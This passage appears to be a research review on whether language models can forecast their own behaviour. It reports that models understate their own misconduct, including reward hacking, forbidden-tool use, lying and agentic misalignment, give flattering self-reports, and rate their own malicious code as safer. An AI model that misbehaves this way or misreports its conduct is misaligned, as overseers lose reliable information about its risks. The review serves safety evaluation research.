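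That 4% is roughly the average share for Capability, and the share for reward hacking is about 10%. On these two evaluations, a self-forecast could hardly be more accurate than a generic one, so a tie is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The shares are much larger for PropensityBench (62%), τ² transfer (69%), DiscrimEval (76%) and τ² policy (about 97%). Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper limit on what a model could report, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison and may include quirks that no model could describe. They use it to rank the evaluations and don't rely on the exact values.

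### Ranking the conditions

The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and measured rates on the held-back conditions.

| What the forecaster has | Method | r |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| | Generic question | 0.16 |
| | Which of two situations the model is more likely to act in | 0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Question about the model itself | 0.19 |
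| | Forecast by another model, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Question about the model itself | 0.24 |
| | Generic question | 0.28 |
| | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| No answers from any model | Average of other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

With only a description, models' forecasts for themselves barely predicted what they did. Forecasts for AI in general did better, but their advantage depends on wording. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the description addressed the model as "you". Changing only the subject of the final question, from the model to AI in general, raised the correlation between forecast and behavior from 0.11 to 0.19. When the researchers rewrote the description in the third person, the correlations were 0.07 for the model itself and 0.06 for AI in general.

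With the exact items, the difference between the two questions is within the margin of error. Almost all of it comes from PropensityBench, where the correlation was 0.43 for the generic question and 0.06 for the question about the model itself. Averaged over the other eight evaluations, both correlations are about 0.26. Both are weak forecasts, since a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation between conditions.

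The self-forecasts did better than the generic ones on the two airline evaluations, by 0.20 on each. These evaluations are among those with the most model-specific behavior, so self-knowledge should show up there. But each model had only seven test conditions there, and correlations from so few are very unstable. The "exact items" in agentic evaluations also include only the opening of the task. A model that sees a customer's first message doesn't know how hard the customer will push later, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation. The five evaluations without tools are a fairer test, because the model sees everything that defines the condition.

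Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, which gives the average of other models' answers an advantage over a single model's answer. The average's score of 0.35 therefore doesn't prove that any one of those models predicts another model's behavior better than that model predicts its own. The other models' measured rates are the best predictor in the table, but a developer who has built a test for other models can usually run it on her own model. The rates are most useful for a new model that she hasn't had time to test. They didn't help with the airline's rules, where their correlation was −0.09.

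### Whether the answer is about the model that gives it

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's self-forecasts with every model's measured rates to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of AI. With the exact items, the self-forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own conduct and at 0.25 with that of other models. This small difference suggests that the forecasts contained little private information about the forecaster.

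The six smaller models also forecast one another's accuracy on exam subjects, with each model identified by name. On average, a model's forecasts under its own name were no better (0.16) than its forecasts for the others (0.15). The other five models all ranked Llama-3.3-70B's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.50, compared with Llama's 0.07.

The researchers also tested whether the self-other gap reflects true differences in conduct. Suppose a model gives in more often than other models in law but less often in chemistry. If its forecasts reflect this, its self-forecast should be high relative to its generic forecast in law and low in chemistry. The researchers correlated the gap in each condition with the difference between the model's measured rate and the other models' average. Across two wordings with the description and two with the exact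 items, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05. None was distinguishable from zero, so the gap gave no detectable information about where a model was unusual.

There are some hints elsewhere that models have private information about themselves. After accounting for other models' measured rates, self-forecasts with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with conduct, mainly because of DiscrimEval and sycophancy. But this correlation could also come from useful things a model notices in the questions that other models' rates miss, rather than from knowledge of itself.

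When the smaller models were shown exam questions and forecast how a named model would do on them, their forecasts fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). They probably worked through the questions themselves, whichever model they were asked about. If so, a model given a generic question with the exact items can also draw on how it would respond itself, which would help explain why removing "you" worsens forecasts so little. However, Blandfort and Pawar found this better fit on the conditions they used for tuning, and the models' apparent advantage in forecasting their own exam results nearly vanished on the held-back conditions.

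### Reading a model's record

The researchers tested whether a model that has seen how it behaved in other conditions might recognize a pattern that an outsider would miss. They gave each model its own measured rates as examples and asked it to forecast the rest. They also gave the same records to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models reading their own records, a larger difference than chance would explain.

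Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading such records, so the researchers had each of the six smaller models read all six records, with names attached. The forecasts correlated with behavior at 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. The useful information was in the records, and models were no better at using their own.

### Other ways of asking

Models may find it easier to say which of two situations is riskier than to estimate how often they will misbehave. Asking for such comparisons raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. On PropensityBench, every model had forecast that it would never use the forbidden tool, so its ordinary self-forecast could not rank the conditions. Comparisons raised the correlation there from 0 to 0.21. However, they don't tell the developer how often a model will misbehave, and they were no more accurate when the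 models saw the exact items.

In a *list experiment*, a survey technique for embarrassing subjects, people see a list of acts and report only how many of them they would do. Some see a list that includes the sensitive act, and others see the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates what share of people would do the sensitive act, without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations. The resulting forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 (± about 0.1) with the models' conduct. If the models knew how they would behave and were just unwilling to say so, hiding their individual answers should have helped. Blandfort and Pawar did not extend the method to the other models, partly because it took about half of all their forecasting calls.

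Instead of asking a model to predict its behavior, a developer could also test it in substitute situations. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write short scenarios based on each description, ran the models through them and scored what they did. This was the most expensive method, and its average correlation was only 0.14, though it was the best method for agentic misalignment, at 0.56. Showing GPT-5.5 the original test material was meant to improve the scenarios, but it lowered that correlation to 0.27. The new scenarios copied the realistic format of an email inbox but didn't recreate the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

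### How high the forecasts are

A developer who needs to know how often a model will misbehave needs accurate rates, not just a correct ranking of conditions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful or dishonest conduct, self-forecasts were lower than answers to the generic question, by 15 percentage points when made from a description and by 9 points when made with the exact items. The table gives the average errors in the forecast rates, in percentage points. A negative number means the forecast understated the misconduct.

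| Evaluation | Self, description | Generic, description | Self, exact items | Generic, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| τ² policy | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between self and generic forecast levels after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcomes they fixed in advance. But the self-forecast is lower than the generic forecast in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely if the pattern were due to chance. They had also correctly predicted in advance that self-forecasts would understate rates overall.

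Forecasts for AI in general had a smaller average level error than the models' forecasts for themselves in five of the six evaluations when the models saw only a description, and in four of the six when they saw the exact items. But the lower forecast was sometimes more accurate. With only a description, the models were nearly right about their own reward hacking, while their forecasts for AI in general were 31 points too high. With the exact items, they overestimated their own lying on MASK, and their forecasts for AI in general were further off.

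Generic forecasts lose their advantage when errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. Across all nine evaluations, generic forecasts made from a description missed the measured rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for self-forecasts. With the items available, the averages were 24 and 23, respectively. The generic question corrects much of the understatement of harm, but it doesn't make the typical forecast more accurate. A developer deciding whether to release a model may still prefer the generic question, since underestimating misconduct is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

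The averages also leave out some models whose flattering forecasts were correct. Every entry denied that it would ever use PropensityBench's forbidden tools, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, did not use them in any of the ten test conditions. The researchers excluded these results because a rate that is always zero leaves nothing to rank. The exclusion is sensible for a correlation, but it makes the level of self-forecasts look less accurate than it would if all the entries counted. Any generic forecast above zero would have been too pessimistic about these two models.

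### Larger models and more reasoning

The frontier models did not clearly predict their own behavior better than the smaller ones did. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on the four evaluations based on exam questions and demographic decisions, because several frontier models hardly ever misbehaved in the agentic evaluations. Given only a description, the frontier models' self-forecasts had an average correlation 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher. The researchers had expected to rule out more than a small improvement, which was one of the three predictions that failed.

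Among all twelve entries, those that did better on the exam questions also tended to make better self-forecasts from a description (r = 0.48), but not from the exact items. With so few entries, the correlation could easily be due to chance, but it is still possible that later and more capable models know more about themselves.

Reasoning improved some models' forecasts, both for themselves and for AI in general. With the exact items, it raised the correlation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-forecasts by 0.19 and that of its generic forecasts by 0.28. The gains for GPT-5.5 were 0.06 and 0.26, while both correlations fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 5. Reasoning seems to help a model predict how an AI system would respond to a question, but there is no sign that it helps the model predict how its own responses differ from those of other systems.

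### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models how they behave by finetuning each one on its own measured answers to a large set of questions about AI behavior. They wanted each model to learn how much its answers depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the reply that endorsed the behavior. This dependence differs a lot between models, so a general idea of AI would not be enough to predict it.

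All four models learned to predict the habit much better. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts for itself and its behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the habit, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Google's Gemma. The measurements used for training may therefore no longer describe the trained model, so the developer has to measure the behavior again. Training the model on the new measurements might change its behavior once more.

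The training also did little to improve self-forecasts of other behavior. Gemma's self-forecasts of demographic bias improved by 0.41, but partly because its behavior had become more like that of other models and so easier for anyone to predict. Subtracting the improvement in a forecast made without Gemma's input leaves a gain of 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.09 for Llama. Self-forecasts of sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently.

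Binder and colleagues had trained models to predict features of single answers, such as a particular character. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training, Llama's accuracy at predicting such features on unfamiliar types of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-forecasts and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the network already computes something about its next answer, which training can teach it to report, but that no single run of the network contains its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

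### Everyday habits and advice

Harmful conduct could be a special case, because training strongly encourages models to deny it. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied mostly harmless habits, such as whether an agent searches the web, uses emoji or asks questions before it answers. They ran models through 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and another model classified the behavior on 23 dimensions. They then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described the model's usual behavior.

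Models chose the option that matched their own most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The rate ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Models therefore often mispredict even habits that there is little reason to hide. Beating chance does not prove self-knowledge, because many of these habits are common to a whole family of models, and a model could often be right by describing a typical assistant.

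Models also describe their own advice poorly. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote items from personality questionnaires as statements about advice, such as recommending that people try to see a situation from the other person's side. They asked 25 models how much they agreed with these statements, then gave the models dilemmas based on the same statements and recorded which action each model recommended. For this comparison, they used only dilemmas that divided people, so that a model could not just follow an obvious social norm.

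All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weak evidence because, as in Andric's altruism study, a rating on a scale isn't a forecast. A model could also advise against haste in general and still recommend the quicker option in a particular set of dilemmas. The models' self-ratings also often failed to show which models would recommend more impulsive, assertive or empathetic actions than others. This failure of ordering accuracy is stronger evidence, since the choice of scale can't explain it. The study had no questions about AI systems in general, so it doesn't show whether answers to those would have predicted the advice better.

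### When stated preferences do predict conduct

Stated preferences predicted behavior much better in a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities the user should give money to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

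The models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, and refusals are a less obvious consequence of a preference than advice is.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found, but the task was much easier. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the network can produce a short answer to both in the same way. Models might deny a willingness to blackmail someone, but they had no such reason to deny a preference between two recipients. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar consistency in seven models, whose earlier choices between outcomes predicted new choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy. These results show that models choose consistently,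 but they don't show whether models can forecast how often they will do something in an unfamiliar situation.

Slama and colleagues also did not check whether one model's preferences would predict another model's advice. If most models favor the same recipients, another model's ranting might have predicted the advice nearly as well. The results therefore show that developers can learn something useful by asking a model about its preferences, but not that the model has information about itself that outsiders lack.

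The link weakened when the models did tasks other than choosing a recipient. In one experiment, a user could win money for one of the entities if the model answered reading questions correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, two showed no clear effect, and one tended to be less accurate. The differences were under one percentage point. On longer tasks, which required web research or breaking into a practice computer system, preferences had no detectable effect on performance. The researchers compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities on these longer tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

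## Why a model's answer about itself is flattering

The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested forecast less harmful conduct for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they forecast exam results from a description, where a high number is flattering, they put themselves 7 percentage points above agents in general. On the demographic-bias evaluation, where neither direction is flattering, the difference was at most 3 points. Asking a model about itself therefore seems to move its answer toward whatever sounds better, rather than simply lowering the number.

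There are at least four possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who gets the flattering forecast | Before assistant training | When the model can answer without admitting anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies how people write about "I" and "most people" | Whoever the model takes "I" to be | Gap already present | Forecast no more accurate |
| It recites a shared picture of how AI assistants behave | Any AI assistant | Depends on what people have written about AI | Forecast no more accurate |
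| Assistant training rewards it for disclaiming harm | The assistant, mainly when an act sounds harmful | Gap small or absent | Forecast perhaps less flattering, but no more accurate |
| It avoids incriminating itself | Only the model itself | No clear prediction | Forecast more accurate |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, training could strengthen a habit that the model already picked up from human writing.

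Models' self-forecasts resemble each other, and the best explanation is that the models share a picture of AI assistants. On demographic bias, the smaller models' self-forecasts correlated at 0.74 with each other but at only 0.35 with the forecasting model's own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also report that the average of other models' self-forecasts is too low by almost exactly as much as a model's own self-forecast. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because if both errors are averages over the same models, the same forecasts go into both and the errors have to be almost equal.

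If models had the same flattering picture of all AI systems, they would predict equally good conduct for themselves and for AI agents in general, and there would be no gap. For such a picture to explain the gap, models must associate better conduct with an assistant like themselves than with "capable AI agents", a phrase that may also call to mind rogue machines from fiction.

### Giving a model another identity

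Researchers can test whom a model flatters by changing which model it identifies as. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji did this with a word game in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "failure", and writes one of the names after each word. An unbiased model would favor its own name about 50% of the time.

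The researchers first used the companies' public websites, where hidden instructions tell a model which model it is. They then used the interface for software developers, where, without such instructions, GPT-4o readily agreed that it was Claude 2.0. Finally, they added one line that gave the model either its true identity or a rival's.

| GPT-4o | Favored GPT over Claude | Favored GPT over Gemini |
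|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90% | 98% |
| Developer interface, no identity given | 51% | 53% |
| Told it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| Told it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed its preferences, though less completely. It favored Gemini over GPT 99% of the time under its true identity, and 56% of the time when told that it was GPT. The preference also transferred to an invented model called Kingo, which the models can't have learned to favor beforehand.

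The assigned identity also affected practical advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of two imaginary medical chatbots, one powered by GPT and one by Gemini. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.77 points and the Gemini chatbot 4.61. When assigned the Gemini identity, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 tests involving job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models favored the option that matched their assigned identity, but only one of the differences was 0.4 points or more.

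These results fit the idea that models, like people, have learned to associate "I" with good things. Private knowledge doesn't easily explain them, because GPT-4o has no inside information about Gemini. But a model told that it is Gemini may also praise Google because it is playing a role. Lehr and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts of harmful conduct, so their results don't show that a model's moral forecasts would change with its identity.

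Blandfort and Pawar did ask for such forecasts, although they varied the model being asked about instead of the forecaster's identity. The six smaller models in their study each forecast how often every one of the six, identified by name, would use the forbidden tools in PropensityBench. Every model forecast almost zero for itself and for the other five, but gave higher and more varied forecasts for AI agents in general. On this evaluation, the flattering answer applied to every named model, as the shared-picture explanation predicts, and self-protection would not explain the low forecasts for other models.

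The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The word game forces a choice between two names, which can reveal a slight preference that separate forecasts of zero would hide.

The other half of the copying explanation, about "most people", has less support. If models had copied people's cynicism, they should attribute selfish motives to others. But GPT-4 overestimated how much people give away in the dictator game. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, models also rated a potential whistleblower's hostile motives 1.07 scale points lower than people did.

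### Rating an act after taking it

Models are also lenient about what they have just done. In an experiment from *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), a model rated the risk of an action, such as clicking a link in a phishing email. The researchers then made it take the action and rate the risk again. Across 65 high-risk situations, the average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale. Not all models became more lenient on every task. When the ten models rated the harmfulness of essays, three shifted in one direction and seven in the other.

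*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to learn that an act was its own. Either the researchers told it "you wrote this," or the act appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. For insecure computer code, telling the model it was the author made little difference, typically under half a point out of 10, but having the code appear as its earlier output made a large one. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

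The leniency was strongest when the model had written the code itself, and often vanished when another model's code took its place in the conversation. It was also greater for bad code than for good code, which made the ratings less useful. In a fresh conversation, working code had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than faulty code. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the chance fell to 89%. Having the model reason more did not consistently help.

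These findings count against any explanation in which the word "you" alone makes a model lenient. A model that was avoiding self-incrimination should also have been more lenient when told that the insecure code was its own. The results fit better with a tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text, which may involve the model recognizing its own output. That tendency can't explain a flattering forecast in a new conversation, where the model has not done anything yet. It could make a forecast more flattering if a developer asks an agent about its future conduct halfway through a task.

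### Actor and observer

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. For example, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or a badly chosen setting. Half the records involved an agent working for a person, and half involved two agents working together.

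Each model judged every record twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (the circumstances). The six models produced 1,200 pairs of judgments. In 258 of them (22%), the model chose the external cause as the agent and the internal cause as the reviewer. The reverse happened in only 45 (4%), so random inconsistency can't explain the pattern. In the other 75%, the model chose the same cause in both roles.

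The model had not caused the failure in either role, so this difference came from the role alone. The result fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that models inherit the bias from human text, since a model that copied how people write in each role would show the same difference. The instructions may also have contributed, because asking for an audit encourages a model to look for faults.

GPT-5.1 showed the bias less often when the other party was a human user (5 of 100 records) than when it was another agent (23 of 100). In 94 of the records with a human user, it blamed the agent whichever role it was given. Assistant training may have taught it not to blame users. If so, training can make a model judge itself more harshly as well as more leniently.

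*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes another double standard that models share with people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor, and combined the evidence much as probability theory requires. When they evaluated a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person's competence and morality more harshly than human participants did. Copying people does not obviously explain the extra harshness. Training against sexist statements could, but the experiment did not test this.

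### What assistant training changes

Early evidence of flattering self-descriptions came from personality questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 a 100-item test in batches. When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers moved 1.20 human standard deviations toward the socially desirable end. Given five questions, it could identify the test as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling it that the test was a personality survey had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five questions.

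Researchers have since tried to prevent this bias and find its source. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) presents 30 pairs of statements, with the two in each pair about equally desirable, so that a model can't just favor the nicer one. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared six small models before and after assistant training. The trained versions described themselves as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, half a standard deviation more agreeable and one standard deviation less neurotic. They did not reliably describe themselves as more conscientious or extraverted, although people consider those traits desirable too.

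*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also compares models before and after training, and finds that changes in their questionnaire answers did not consistently match changes on a second measure of their values. This gives some reason to doubt that the trained models really became more agreeable.

If training rewards models for disclaiming harm, the effect should be greatest when the harm is easy to recognize. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research that fits this prediction. Models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when only dialect indicated it, particularly after training on human feedback.

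Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in self-forecasts. Given a general description of reward hacking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would do this 75% of the time. When the researchers explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, the forecast fell to 0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%. The explanation didn't help the smaller models' forecasts rank the exam subjects more accurately, so these models seem to have reacted to how bad the act sounded. But a model protecting itself might react the same way.

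None of these comparisons measured the self-other gap. No study appears to have asked the same model, before and after assistant training, both what it would do and what others would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* comes closest. It tested four versions of OLMo, one of which predicted that people would report crimes more often than it would itself. But the versions differed in size as well as training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

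Comparing models before and after assistant training could help show whether they copy the self-other gap from people or acquire it during that training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models from several families resemble people more before assistant training than after it. If models copied the gap from people, it should already exist before assistant training. The test would be difficult to design, because a model at that stage has no settled "I". It would continue an interview as whichever speaker the text suggested, often a person.

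### Whether models hold back a better forecast

According to the self-incrimination explanation, a model could give a better forecast but doesn't, because the forecast is about itself. There is some evidence that it could, since models ranked situations better when they compared two of them or answered about AI agents in general.

There is much less evidence for the second. The list experiment, which hides individual answers, did not improve the forecasts. The denials also continued under promises of anonymity and third-person wording. Blandfort and Pawar then tried slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick began to admit to some misuse of the forbidden tools in 9 of 23 conditions, and its forecasts correlated with its conduct at 0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models, so its effect may depend on a quirk of Llama 4 Maverick.

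Even when a model's denial hides useful knowledge, that knowledge may not be private to the model. Blandfort and Pawar asked Claude Sonnet 4 to forecast the six smaller models' use of the forbidden tools without showing it their records. Its forecasts varied where the six had all answered zero. For one model, they had a correlation of 0.83 with actual behavior, though Claude Sonnet 4 had no access to that model's inner workings. If the six models were withholding anything, it could have been the same general knowledge of how AI systems behave. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

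Looking inside a model could provide a more direct test. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* describes a method that researchers could adapt. The study trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a network's internal activity how strongly it represents something, such as a motive. It compared the probes' readings with the ratings that Gemma 4 12B gave a whistleblower. On the study's scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

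When the whistleblower reported a colleague internally, the probe's reading for intent to harm was 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. For concern for others, the reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. So the model exaggerated good motives but showed no sign of hiding a belief in bad ones. This was one small model judging a person, so the result may not apply to models' forecasts of their own behavior. If it did, a model that forecast no misconduct might not be hiding a worse forecast.

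### Intentions and circumstances

The leading explanation for people's flattering self-forecasts is that they think of their own intentions and overlook circumstances they consider when predicting what others will do, as students did in the spilled-puzzle study. A model that did the same would give lower self-forecasts for harmful acts, and its self-forecasts would change less from one situation to another.

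The smaller models that Blandfort and Pawar tested fit this description. In a test of wording, the final question asked about either the model itself or AI in general, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The models gave the same forecast for every condition in 29% of the combinations of model and evaluation when the question was about themselves, and in 12% when it was about AI in general. Of the self-forecasts, 72% were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the forecasts about AI in general.

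A forecast that is always zero is both very low and insensitive to circumstances, so these figures alone can't separate the two errors. If naming the model only raised or lowered the forecasts overall, self-forecasts and generic forecasts would rank the conditions in nearly the same order. But when the models had only a description, their rank correlation was about 0.25. Random variation doesn't explain most of this disagreement, because repeated forecasts were very consistent. Asking a model about itself therefore changes which situations it considers risky, as well as how risky it considers them.

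The written answers also resemble the human pattern. When a model was asked what it would do, it tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", which reads more like a commitment than an estimate. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model discussed causes, such as how training affects the weight assistants give to a user's confidence.

However, students who thought about circumstances made better forecasts, while models that did so often did not. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, the models' generic forecasts still varied more than their self-forecasts but correlated just as poorly with conduct. Models responded to more circumstances when asked about AI in general, but not reliably to the right ones. The clearest exception is PropensityBench, where generic forecasts based on the exact test items were much more accurate.

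The contrast in sensitivity is stronger in the crime-reporting study, where closeness to the criminal affected the models' forecasts for people much more than their forecasts for themselves. A person who made such forecasts about themselves would seem to be neglecting circumstances, but the forecasts may be accurate for a model, which has no relatives.

Models do sometimes mention circumstances when they write about themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models blamed circumstances more often when they played the agent that had failed. A model that merely lacked information about its circumstances would have no reason to mention them more often when they excuse its failure.
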